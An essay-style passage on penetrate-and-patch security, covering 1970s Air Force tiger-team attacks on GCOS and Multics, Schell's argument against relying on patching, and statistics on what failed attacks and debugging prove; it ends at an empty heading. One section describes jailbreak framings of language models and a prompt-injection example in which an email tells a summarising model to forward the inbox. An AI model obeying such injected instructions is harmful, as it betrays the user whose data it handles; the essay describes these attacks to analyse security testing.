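# Penetrate-and-patch: the case against securing systems by fixing what attackers find

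## What penetrate-and-patch is

Penetrate-and-patch is an attempt to secure a computer system by repeatedly attacking it and fixing the flaws that each attack reveals. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), a survey of fifty documented flaws, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory wrote that early work in computer security relied on this method. In most cases, they wrote, the task was "unending" because more flaws always seemed to appear. Fixes sometimes introduced new flaws, and the analysts could not repair some flaws because the system depended on them to run.

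This is a summary of experience, not a measurement. Landwehr and colleagues base the word "unending" on two publications from the late 1970s, and they warn that the fifty flaws in their survey are not a random sample. The experience led researchers to try to build systems that would meet their security requirements from the start. But the survey adds that systems built with better methods still need testing, so its criticism of penetrate-and-patch is not an argument against attacking one's own systems.

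A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its rules forbid. What counts as a flaw therefore depends on the rules. Landwehr and colleagues point out that letting users install their own programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system, while forbidding it to the owner of a personal computer would be ridiculous. Many flaws are accidents, but people also plant them. A trap door is a planted flaw that stays inactive until its author triggers it. Their survey gives the example of a cash machine whose program should accept a customer if the number typed in matches the number on the card. A dishonest programmer adds a few characters so that the program also accepts 9999 with any card.

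An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, often a small program. A patch is a change to an existing system that removes or blocks a particular flaw.

### The loop on a small program

Suppose a clinic runs a website where patients read letters from their doctors. When a patient logs in and clicks on a letter, the site fetches it by number, so the address in the browser ends in, say, 1041. The clinic's rule is that patients may read only their own letters.

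The clinic hires a tester. She logs in with an ordinary patient's account, changes the letter number in the address bar from 1041 to 1042, and sees a stranger's blood results. The program had checked that she had an account but not whether the letter was hers. In her report, she lists the steps so that the clinic can repeat the attack, and explains how serious it is. A programmer adds a line of code that compares the name on the letter with the name on the account. The tester tries to open letter 1042 again and can't, so the clinic releases the corrected version.

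Some months later, another tester notices a "print" button, which fetches letters through a separate piece of code that has no such check, and uses it to print letter 1042. The programmer responds more sensibly this time, moving the check into a single routine that both pages use. Because doctors and receptionists need to read everybody's letters, the routine skips the check for staff, whom it identifies from a field that the browser sends with each request. This repair blocks both earlier attacks but introduces a new flaw. Someone changes the field to "staff" and can again read every letter in the clinic.

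After each round, the clinic had fixed every flaw it knew of, but that had also been true the day before each attack.

The clinic example is not evidence about real systems, because its inventor decided how long the program would keep failing. A real program might have shown no more failures after the print button, and the clinic would then have had to decide what that meant.

### Maintenance, testing and reliance

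The only serious dispute about penetrate-and-patch is over relying on repeated cycles of finding and patching flaws to make a system secure. Arguments most often go wrong because people confuse this reliance with two practices that look similar from the outside: patching as maintenance and penetration testing as one check among several.

Patching as maintenance means keeping installed software up to date. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) compare it to servicing a company's vehicles. Software may at any time contain flaws that its owner does not know about, and an attack that exploits one is called a zero-day attack. The risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers start writing exploits for it. Only a patch or an upgrade can then remove the flaw without removing some of the software's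 functions.

Even hostile critics of penetrate-and-patch don't object to patching itself. Ranum (2000), in *The Network Police Blotter*, reduced the method to "find a bug, fix a bug", over and over, and called it "kludging your way into heaven", a kludge being a clumsy repair. But he also looked forward to software that would update itself overnight, and he welcomed a new Microsoft tool that checked whether a web server had its latest security patches. He worried that vendors who could issue one patch after another would see no point in getting a release right.

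Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system, using the tools and techniques a real adversary might use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines it, in *CHECK penetration testing*, as "a method for gaining assurance" in a system's security, which sounds at first like the claim that critics reject. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* gives a fuller and more modest version of the advice. It likens the test to a financial audit, in which outside auditors check whether the finance team is doing its daily job of tracking the money. On this view, a successful attack mainly reveals a weakness in the organisation's own search for flaws, and the test should not be the main way of finding them. The British government's manual for digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024), tells teams to test frequently while they build, with a report after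 every round, and also to follow a secure design approach from the first phase of the project. Without the secure design work, the rounds of testing and reporting could easily be mistaken for penetrate-and-patch.

The value of such a test depends a good deal on when it happens. Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, wrote in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005) that penetration testing is "best experienced in moderation". He complained that the usual commercial test came at the end of development, ran for a fixed number of days, and turned up one or two problems when the money and time for repairs had gone. Fixing those problems made everybody feel good but did not necessarily make the system more secure. McGraw did see an advantage in testing a system where it runs, since a firewall may protect a weak program there, and he thought testers did far better when they started from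 an analysis of where the risks lay.

People rely on the loop when they infer from it that a system is secure. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, described this reasoning in *Computer Security* (1979). An advocate of the system searches for ways in, patches any that turn up, and then argues that there is no way in because he knows of none. An organisation can patch every month and hire testers every spring without making this argument. A rough test is to ask what case for security it would have if nobody had ever attacked the system. If the clinic relied on the loop, it would have no case. It would still have one, perhaps a weak one, if it could show that every letter has to pass through one short routine and that someone competent had read that routine carefully.

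Defenders of penetrate-and-patch reply that hardly anybody relies on the loop in so bare a form. Errata Security's *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) answered a later essay by Ranum. The post conceded that testing would be worthless if it meant hiring strangers to find some bugs, claim success and start over, but argued that a proper test leads to more than a fix for the single flaw. When a tester guesses a password, the organisation should strengthen its rules for all passwords and keep auditing them. When a tester breaks in through a buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than fits there), the organisation should turn on protections that make all such errors harder to use. The correction is fair, because an organisation that learns about a whole class of flaws from one example has done more than patch. But it then faces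 the clinic's question about classes of flaws, and needs some reason to think that no further classes exist.

### No known flaw, and reason to believe there is none

The clinic lacks assurance, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, including against attacks nobody has tried. Ross Anderson begins *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, with a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that one can make a design so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies, or so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies. The simplicity of the first design is a reason to believe it has no deficiencies. Saying that the second has no obvious deficiencies means only that the people who have looked haven't seen any, and this can stop being true overnight, without any change to the system, if someone cleverer looks.

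NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) states that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation allows them to declare an arbitrary system secure. The word "arbitrary" seems to allow for systems built so that an argument can cover every case, which gives the builders more to go on than what observers happened to see. NIST's standard is an "adequately secure" system, one that meets a minimum tolerable level and is as secure as is reasonably practicable given cost, schedule and performance. Assurance therefore comes in degrees, and it always concerns some particular property. For example, someone can be confident that patients cannot read each other's letters without being confident that the clinic's program will stay running.

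Anderson writes that assurance used to mean evaluating a finished product, but is now increasingly about how long and how diligently the vendor will patch it. He describes phones and laptops as "sort-of secure" because they get monthly patches. In the preface to the third edition of his book, he writes that bugs are everywhere and exploits are inevitable, so engineers had better be good at detecting attacks, fixing bugs and recovering.

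This position is respectable, but it concerns a different property. A promise of quick repair covers what happens after someone has found a flaw, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm the first successful attack does. The owner of a hacked phone may lose an afternoon, but a patient whose letter a stranger has read cannot make it private again by installing an update.

### Language models

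People now use the same vocabulary for language models, the systems behind chatbots, though these are unusual programs. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and, after each prediction, adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text its developers would rather it didn't. Developers then train it further to give the answers they want. They show it examples of good replies, or have people or other models score its replies and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. At this stage the model learns, among other things, to refuse requests for poison recipes. It has no line of code for this refusal that a programmer could find and check,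 as the clinic's programmer could with the line about names.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. The user might ask for a dangerous recipe as a speech by a chemist in a play, or spread the request over a dozen innocent-looking questions. With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, someone asks a model to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's instruction as one run of text, and it may follow the stranger's instruction. Red-teaming is the current name for authorised attack in general. For language models, it means that staff, hired outsiders and other models search for inputs that produce forbidden behaviour. Developers then train the model further on what they find, or put a filter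 in front of it, and the red team tries again.

That looks very much like the clinic, but it is less clear whether the likeness goes deeper, partly because it is hard to say what would count as the end of the process. The clinic's program has a finite number of lines and so, presumably, a finite number of flaws. If nobody adds code, and every repair removes one flaw without creating another, the process must eventually end. Errata Security made more or less this argument in a post claiming that if the industry had stopped developing and spent ten years fixing Windows 98 and its contemporaries, no vulnerabilities would have remained in them, and that new code keeps introducing more. The post gave no evidence for this, and the industry has never stopped development long enough to test it. A language model has no lines of code to work through in this way, and there are too many possible inputs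 to count.

Even if the loop of finding and patching flaws did end, attackers also couldn't tell whether the system had no flaws left or they had run out of ideas, because their attacks would fail in both cases. This leaves open whether the loop converges and how anyone would know.

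## The Air Force evaluations of the 1970s and the argument drawn from them

The case against relying on penetrate-and-patch comes largely from the US Air Force's experience with time-sharing computers. Until the 1960s a large computer ran one person's program at a time. Time-sharing let many people use the same machine at once from separate terminals. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's worry about computer security to this change, because different users' programs and data now shared the machine's main memory and the users could not see one another. Universities mostly needed to stop one program from accidentally overwriting another. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that military systems needed more, and that their designers had to treat programs as hostile.

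The Air Force held information at several levels of secrecy and wanted people to share a computer even when some of them were not cleared for everything on it, an arrangement known as multilevel use. The operating system, the program that runs the computer, would have to keep users from material they were not cleared to see. If nobody trusted it to do this, the Air Force could buy a separate computer for each level, wipe the machine between sessions, or investigate every user and clear them all for the most secret material on it. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) repeats an estimate that the extra cost might come to $100 million a year. Commanders therefore had a strong reason to want to believe that an operating system was secure.

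### The Anderson panel

Early in 1972 Roger Schell, then a major, commissioned a study from a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. James P. Anderson, a consultant, combined their contributions into a report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). (He is not Ross Anderson, who wrote the textbook on security engineering.) The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system from inside.

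Tiger teams, groups authorised to attack a system to find its flaws, were already in use. The panel doubted their value as a test because the result depended so heavily on who was in the team. Fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to break in, the security state of the system was still "unknown", though the panel added that no known tiger team had failed.

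No tiger team was reported to have failed as of 1972, so the point that a failed attack doesn't prove a system secure was largely academic. Schell later wrote that the Air Force had in a sense been lucky to have such poor security. He expected the greater danger to come when a tiger team failed and people found it plausible to conclude that the computer was secure.

The record covers only known results, and Karger and Schell complain that managers whose systems had fallen to a tiger team rarely let anyone publish the details. This reluctance would hide successful attacks, but a manager whose system had held out would have had good reason to tell people. The record is therefore probably about right for the few systems that anyone seriously attacked. There is some dispute about the Adept-50, a late-1960s operating system with built-in military security rules. MacKenzie and Pottinger report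 that people disagreed about how easy it was to defeat.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) called it "futile" to patch known faults in the operating systems of the time, without a better technical foundation, if the aim was multilevel security. These systems ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A mistake almost anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine, and the vendor's next update might well add another.

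The panel distinguished this from rewriting selected parts of an operating system to match a precise statement of what it was supposed to protect. Rewriting was the panel's most controversial recommendation. The members had little hope for it but thought it deserved a feasibility study because the Air Force could not replace all its existing computers.

### GCOS, before and after repair

Schell's 1979 article describes only evaluations he had taken part in. The tiger team had an ordinary user's access to a small part of the information on the machine and tried to reach the rest. According to Schell, it found serious weaknesses every time, after a few hours or days. On an IBM computer that held sensitive material about the choice of Air Force contractors, the team asked for the password file by name, and the machine printed it.

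Three of the evaluations examined GCOS, a General Electric operating system that later passed to Honeywell. One copy ran in the Pentagon, where it handled secret work from secured terminals, and its advocates wanted to add unsecured terminals for unclassified work. Whenever a user logged in, GCOS copied part of its password list into main memory to check the user's password, then left the copy there. The tiger team found that it could print the passwords without leaving a trace.

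After this, some advocates argued that government designers would avoid such flaws because they were more aware of security. An organisation that processed intelligence data put what Schell calls a substantial effort into fixing basically the same system. The tiger team easily got round the fixes. Any user could reach any information on the machine, as well as classified information on other computers in its network.

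Another organisation chose GCOS for a major command and control system, under a contract that required multilevel security. An extensive evaluation found many deep and complex flaws that "defied practical repair", and the evaluators declared the computer "insecurable".

Only the intelligence organisation's system is strictly a case of repair followed by a new attack. Schell does not say which flaws the organisation had fixed, or whether the tiger team used a new flaw or one that the repairers had missed. The verdict on the command and control system is a judgement about cost and difficulty, and other engineers might have judged differently.

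Karger and Schell's report supports the GCOS story in outline. They cite documents on penetrations of GCOS and of the version used in the military's worldwide command and control system, which is probably the one Schell meant, and they also conclude that patches could not correct such systems. They explain that little detail is available to check because most penetration reports carried severe restrictions on distribution. The Anderson panel separately said that the operating system on Honeywell's 6000 series, the machines used for worldwide command and control, had several major flaws that any user who could program could exploit.

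### The Multics evaluation

Multics is a much better documented case, and it is harder to dismiss because its designers had cared about security from the start. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls that in the mid-1960s anyone who could run a program on a computer could take it over. The Multics team wanted access controls that nobody could bypass. Schell wrote in 1979 that Multics had the best security design of any system the tiger team had encountered.

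Karger and Schell worked on Multics from March 1972 to June 1973 to see whether it could serve Pentagon users at two levels, Secret and Top Secret. The work took less than half of one person's time. They set out to find one flaw each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They developed each attack on a machine at the Rome Air Development Center and then used it on the one at MIT, trying to act as a real spy would and to keep the staff from noticing.

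To test the hardware, the evaluators wrote a program that ran for 1,100 hours and attempted some twenty operations, most of them forbidden, two to four thousand times each. While experimenting with the program, they found a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access check. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification made to the machine at MIT, which the company had then made at every other site.

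The software flaw that Schell retells involves the numbered rings into which Multics sorted programs. Ring 0 held the core of the operating system and had the most privileges, while users' own programs ran further out. To request a service from ring 0, a user's program passed it a pointer to the place in memory where ring 0 should read or write. A dishonest user could pass a pointer to a place he had no right to change, and ring 0 might change it for him because it did have the right.

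Multics therefore checked each pointer before acting on it. The checking routine copied the user's list of pointers into ring 0 so that another program couldn't alter it during the check. It then followed each pointer and looked up whether the user had permission to access the location it led to. If so, the ring 0 program followed the pointer again to do its work.

The attack worked because Multics followed the pointer twice. The processor allowed a pointer to pass through a kind of counter, which advanced one place each time the processor used it. Suppose the attacker writes a table with two lines. Line 1 leads to his own file, and line 2 leads to protected data that only ring 0 may change. He sets the counter to line 1 and passes ring 0 a pointer that goes through it. The checking routine follows the pointer to line 1 and finds, correctly, that he may write in his own file. But following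 the pointer has moved the counter to line 2, so when the ring 0 program follows the same pointer, it writes over the protected data. If a ring 0 program followed its pointers more than twice, the attacker only had to add lines to the table.

The designers copied the list so that nobody could change a request between the check and the action, but they had not considered that the check itself could change the request.

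MIT had independently fixed this flaw in February 1973 by rejecting any pointer that used such a feature. Karger and Schell called the correction "brute force" and wrote that it dealt with this trick but not with the general problem of checking what users pass to ring 0. The machine at Rome had not yet received the change, and they confirmed that the attack worked there.

Schell's 1979 account is slightly different. He writes that the user could change the request after the check, and he attributes the flaw to a shortcut taken for efficiency. In 1974 he and Karger had blamed ad hoc programming that overlooked a class of pointers, and had given efficiency as the reason for a different flaw. In that case, moving between rings was slow, so the designers had let a highly privileged routine run in the user's ring, although its safeguards could handle only mistakes, not malice. Schell seems to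 have confused the two flaws. This doesn't weaken his argument, but it is a reason to prefer the 1974 report for details. According to that report, the first attempt to exploit the privileged routine, in June 1972, crashed the system, and the maintenance staff blamed a faulty disk read.

The team even planted a trap door in the manufacturer's master copy of Multics. Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that nobody could certify Multics as secure and that it was unfit for open multilevel use. But they also found its design principles significantly better than those of its contemporaries. They considered Multics good enough for a setting where all users had at least a Secret clearance, and a suitable base for a certifiable system.

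### The corrected machine

Honeywell then brought out a new Multics computer, the 6180. Schell writes that it corrected all the implementation flaws the tiger team had reported, but that the team still broke into it at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, using a new flaw that the corrections had introduced.

This is the best-known kind of evidence against penetrate-and-patch, but Schell gives it only a few lines. Karger and Schell did their main work before the 6180 was available, so their report has only preliminary findings on it. One flaw they list is the lack of a "call limiter". Software had imitated the rings on the old computer, while the 6180 enforced them in hardware. The new hardware could also restrict where a user's call entered a privileged program, but only if the software supplied the limit. Hunt (1974) describes the same gap from MIT's side in *Multics Security Holes List, Revision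 6*, and reports that programmers were by then setting the limits for the core system in an improvised way. Such a flaw could arise only with the new hardware, so it fits Schell's description, though he does not say which flaw the team used at Phoenix.

The 6180 was also a new processor, so the episode is evidence about redesign as much as about patching. Karger and Schell thought it reasonable to expect faults in such new and complex hardware. One appeared the first time an Air Force analyst logged in, when the test program from the earlier study accidentally crashed the machine.

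Hunt's list contains a clearer case of a repair that created a flaw, and it comes from people defending Multics. One system module kept its data in a file, and would use any existing file with the right name. A user could put his own file there first and later overwrite the module's data. The repair made the system reset the permissions on whatever file it found, which shut the user out. But a malicious user could now leave a link under that name to a file that other people needed. The system would follow the link, reset the permissions on that file, and lock out its authorized users. By Hunt's account, this second problem was still open in February 1974.

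The general problem of checking pointers also remained. The new hardware checked them properly only if programs copied them with the right instructions, and an early compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) had used the wrong ones. That compiler had produced more than a fifth of the procedures still in ring 0. Hunt proposed either recompiling them all or auditing each one.

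The list has more than twenty entries. Many describe ways to slow or crash the system rather than read protected data. Programmers had partially fixed some of them, which stopped the common accidents but not a determined attacker. Jerome Saltzer of MIT sent the list to nineteen people, including Schell, with a covering note saying that none of the holes was a fundamental design error. He wrote that all were simple "implementation goofs" or local slips that MIT could correct without revising any basic assumption.

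Schell did not really dispute this, since he too attributed the flaws in Multics to implementation. He and Saltzer disagreed about how reassuring this was. Saltzer's point matters a good deal if there are few such mistakes and the programmers are working through them. We cannot establish that from a list in its sixth revision alone, because it mixes old entries with newly reported ones.

### Attackers with a design of their own

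The evidence covers perhaps half a dozen systems, all large operating systems that somebody wanted to use for military secrets. Schell warned against inferring from his examples that particular flaws were common. The Multics study cannot show that flaws never run out, because Karger and Schell were looking for one flaw per area, describe their software search as neither exhaustive nor systematic, and did not try to find out how many flaws remained.

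The people who carried out the attacks also favoured an alternative. Schell had proposed the security kernel, a small part of a system through which all access must pass, so that only this part has to be correct. He had run the Air Force programme to develop it, which his superiors ordered closed in August 1976. His article opens with an imaginary KGB officer telling his colleagues the good news that the Americans have given up the work, and it ends with Schell asking his superiors to resume it.

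The main documents are less independent than they look. Schell co-wrote the Multics report, wrote the 1979 article, and commissioned the Anderson panel, which took up his idea of the kernel. MacKenzie and Pottinger, who are outside historians, also say that serious tiger teams seemed always to succeed, even after expensive patching, but the testimony they quote for this is Schell's.

None of this makes the penetrations doubtful. MIT had good reason to deny the flaws in Multics, but it kept a list of them. Schell's interest is more likely to have affected which episodes he chose to tell and how readily he called a system beyond repair. It shows in one place, where he departs from his own rule and finds it "interesting to note" that a tiger team tried and failed to penetrate a laboratory prototype of the kernel. By the Anderson panel's standard, the failed attack did not show whether the kernel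 was secure.

### Schell's case in five premises

Several of Schell's reasons concern how likely an attack is. For example, telephone lines exposed military computers to strangers, and junior staff with no special training had consistently broken in when told to try. An attacker could also perfect a method on another computer of the same type. The tiger team had done this, using a technique developed on the laboratory machine to get a university's encrypted password list, which it then decoded. These points don't settle whether finding and fixing flaws can make a system secure, but five of his other claims bear directly on that question.

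Premise 1 is that failed attacks prove little. Schell makes this objection to advocates who conclude that a system has no way in because they know of none. Trying every possible program would settle the matter, but it would take longer than the sun will last. The premise holds only if the attacks a team tried are a poor guide to the ones it did not try. This is easy to believe of a system with 100,000 privileged instructions. It is less obvious where earlier teams have always broken in within days, because a competent team's failure would then at least be surprising.

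The second premise is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Schell calls penetrate-and-patch a "game of wits" in which the designer must find and patch every hole while the enemy need find only one. The premise holds only if a single flaw is enough to do serious harm, with no further barrier behind it and nobody likely to step in. The GCOS password flaw fits, because anyone with the passwords could get at everything they protected. The flaws on Hunt's list that let a user hog the processor fit less well, since the operators would notice and no secret would be lost.

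The third premise is that new attackers find new flaws. Schell writes that "new penetrators tend to find new holes," even after earlier teams have found all they could, and that a real enemy will probably bring new people. This requires that a system have many more flaws than any one team can find, and that different people look in different places. Of the five premises, this one gets the least support from his own stories. He took part in all of the evaluations, and in none of them did a new team attack an unchanged system after another team had run out of ideas. He bases the claim on experience, and it may well be sound, but the reader has to take his word for it.

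The fourth premise is that fixes are themselves faulty. Schell's explanation is that holes generally come from oversights in a difficult design problem, not from "rank stupidity", and the person who repairs the design faces the same difficulty. Hunt's list shows that some repairs do create flaws. For the loop to go on forever, however, repairs must create flaws about as fast as they remove them. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, nobody changes it except to repair it, and one repair in ten introduces a new flaw. Fixing the 100 flaws creates 10 more, fixing those creates one, and the whole job takes about 111 repairs. If each repair introduces one new flaw on average, the number of flaws never falls. The evaluations of the 1970s give no figure for this rate.

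The fifth premise is that planted flaws escape the search. Schell writes that tiger teams mostly look for accidental flaws that anyone might happen upon, whereas a trap door can sit almost anywhere in a program and its author designs it to escape detection. The premise holds only if a saboteur has access to the software at some stage and the trap door has a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit by chance. The Anderson panel saw no technical obstacle to planting a trap door, but acknowledged that there was no evidence yet that anyone had maliciously placed one in the system software of the day.

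Schell wrote that penetrating and patching was "not a promising security technique" and that the effort brought a poor return. That conclusion holds if flaws are plentiful, repairs are unreliable and a leftover flaw is dangerous. The stronger claim that penetrating and patching can never make a system secure requires that the supply of flaws be inexhaustible in practice, that repairs add flaws at least as fast as they remove them, or that the system contain planted flaws that no search will find.

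## What a failed attack proves about a system

Schell's point that nobody has time to try every possible attack holds even for a very small part of a system. Suppose the clinic's website has a search box that accepts twenty characters, chosen from the 95 that an ordinary keyboard can type. There are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ ways to fill the box, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need about 10²³ years, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Even then the tester would not have finished, because what a program does with an input often depends on what came before it. The Multics flaw with the moving counter, for example, appeared only when the system followed the same pointer twice.

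A tester therefore has to choose which attacks to try, and Geer and Harthorne (2002) argue in *Penetration Testing: A Duet* that no choice can be complete. To prove a system secure, a tester would need a list of every way it might be insecure and would have to show that none of them applied. No such list exists, and new technology keeps adding ways for systems to be insecure. Geer and Harthorne compare the tester to a doctor, who cannot prove that a patient has no hidden disease. The comparison is fair, but it also supports testing, because a patient whom a good doctor has examined thoroughly is less likely to be ill than one who has never seen a doctor. A failed attack may likewise be some evidence that a system is secure, though not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the tester chose the attacks.

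### The rule of three

The easiest case to calculate has no attacker. Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of the other uses. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run without failure would be very unlikely, so such a run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians usually set the threshold for "unlikely" at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

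Drug regulators require this calculation when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the calculation can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate that the trials do not rule out, and the true rate may be zero.

Even a small bound on the failure rate allows many failures when many people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gets through 10,000 trials without a forbidden answer, which gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot 100 million times a day, the trials are consistent with up to 30,000 forbidden answers a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same kind of projection, multiplying the failure rate in tests by the expected number of queries. To lower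 the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. In that paper's experiments, each model answered each of 90 prompts about 100 times. This is a good way to measure how often a model fails on those prompts, since its answers to the same prompt can vary. But 9,000 clean answers to 90 prompts would be much weaker evidence about a new prompt than clean answers to 9,000 different ones.

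Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean test results are close to worthless only for rare failures, whereas some critics conclude this of all clean results. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that gives in to 0.5% of such prompts is about 14 times as likely to produce a completely clean result as one that gives in to 1%, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. For much rarer failures it is practically 1, and a clean result doesn't help testers choose between the two rates. Kaur calculates that for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot even double the odds that the true rate is half as high.

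On this view, the Anderson panel went too far in calling a system's security "unknown" after a failed attack, because the failure is evidence that the system lacks the flaws such attacks usually find.

By Kaur's arithmetic, a good team's failure can also count for more than thousands of routine tests. Suppose that a team breaks into 90% of bad systems and only 10% of good ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is good rise ninefold. A benchmark designed to detect failures at a rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the team also breaks into 85% of good systems, its failure raises the odds by only half. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. The tiger teams of the 1970s broke into practically everything they attacked, but they had hardly any good systems to try, so nobody could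 have known how often they would break into one.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) examines this assumption for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At Sizewell B, a British power station, engineers tested the software on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in a thousand. Passing all 5,000 is enough for 99% confidence in that claim, provided that the simulated emergencies come in the same proportions as real ones. That is a reasonable hope, because the causes of real emergencies, such as burst pipes, don't depend on which emergencies the software handles worst.

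In one of their examples, a system must handle five classes of event, and it passes 3,000 tests divided among the classes in the proportions its engineers expect. If the engineers are right about the proportions, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. But only six of the tests fall in the rarest class. If an attacker could trigger that class of event at will, only those six tests would be relevant, and the same method would give a bound of 39%.

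Engineers can run extra tests to guard against moderately misjudging how often each class occurs. If the rarest class turns up ten percentage points more often than they expected, the bound in the example rises to 4%, but 300 extra clean tests in that class would have kept it to about 0.2%. They would need about 3,000 clean tests in each of the five classes to keep the bound at 0.1% against someone who can choose any class.

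That remedy still assumes that the attacker picks at random within a class, and real attackers have no reason to. Suppose that exactly one of the 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible entries in the clinic's search box opens the whole database. Random trials would almost certainly never find it, and the failure rate in ordinary use would be practically zero. An attacker who worked out the entry by reading the program would succeed every time. The rule of three estimates how often a system fails by chance, not the probability that someone can make it fail deliberately.

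For the same reason, a single successful attack matters far more to a security engineer than to a statistician. In Kaur's comparison of 1% with 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times. But whoever found the failing prompt may well be able to reuse it.

### What debugging leaves behind

The tests discussed so far leave the system unchanged. Penetrate-and-patch changes it after each failure, and one might hope that enough testing and repair would leave nothing worth finding. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) set out an earlier result of theirs that puts a limit on how often a program can be expected to fail after a given amount of debugging.

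Suppose that a flaw makes a program fail r times an hour on average, and that programmers remove it after the first failure. The chance that the flaw survives t hours of testing is exp(−rt), so it contributes r·exp(−rt) expected failures an hour after testing. This contribution is small if r is high, because testing has almost certainly exposed the flaw, and also if r is very low, because the flaw hardly ever makes the program fail. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rt)·exp(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. The contribution is then at its maximum, 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so N flaws together cause at most N/(et) expected failures an hour.

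For a program with 1,000 flaws and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is 0.037 failures an hour, or one every 27 hours. The table shows what would happen to such a program if all its flaws had the same rate.

| Each flaw causes a failure once in | Flaws left after 10,000 hours of testing | Time between failures before testing | Time between failures after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | almost always 0 | 1 hour | 22,000 hours |
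| 10,000 hours | 368 | 10 hours | 27 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 905 | 100 hours | 111 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 990 | 1,000 hours | 1,010 hours |

The second row is the worst case for the program's users, because after 632 repairs the program still fails every 27 hours, compared with every 10 before. The last row is worse for a security engineer, because users see a failure about once in six weeks and may think the program rather good, while an attacker has 990 flaws to find.

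The limit halves only when the testing time doubles. To guarantee an average of 10,000 hours between failures, the programmers in this example would need to test for about 3.7 million hours.

Real programs seem to improve about this slowly. Brady, Ross Anderson (the textbook author) and Ball (1999) reached a similar result independently in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They started from a puzzle in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The chance that a particular flaw remains falls exponentially as testing goes on, but the failure rate of a whole large system falls only in proportion to 1/t. They argue that this happens because a large system has flaws that cause failures at enormously different rates. Testing soon removes the frequent ones and makes the program much better, but each later improvement takes longer than the last. They also derive a version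 of Murphy's law, in which testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the tests the program has passed.

The derivation uses methods from thermodynamics and at one point relies on the observation that large systems are hard to debug, so it works better as an explanation of slow improvement than as a proof that every large program must improve slowly. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, gives a less pessimistic limit for programs whose flaw rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

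Brady and colleagues also report that, in their own experience of software development, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then reaches diminishing returns, but another tester given the same program often finds important bugs quite quickly. This observation, from people who had nothing to do with the Air Force's tiger teams, somewhat supports Schell's claim that new attackers find new flaws.

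The debugging limit assumes that programmers notice every failure and repair its cause at once, that the repair works without disturbing anything else, and that the tests resemble later use. These assumptions favour the defender. If a flaw has to cause three failures before somebody fixes it, the limit triples, and the example program may fail every 9 hours. A change in use can raise the limit further. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length, in which 99% of the test runs go down one branch. If later use divides evenly between the branches, the limit rises seventeenfold. If an attacker sends every run down the less-tested branch, the same formula gives a factor of about 34.

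### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

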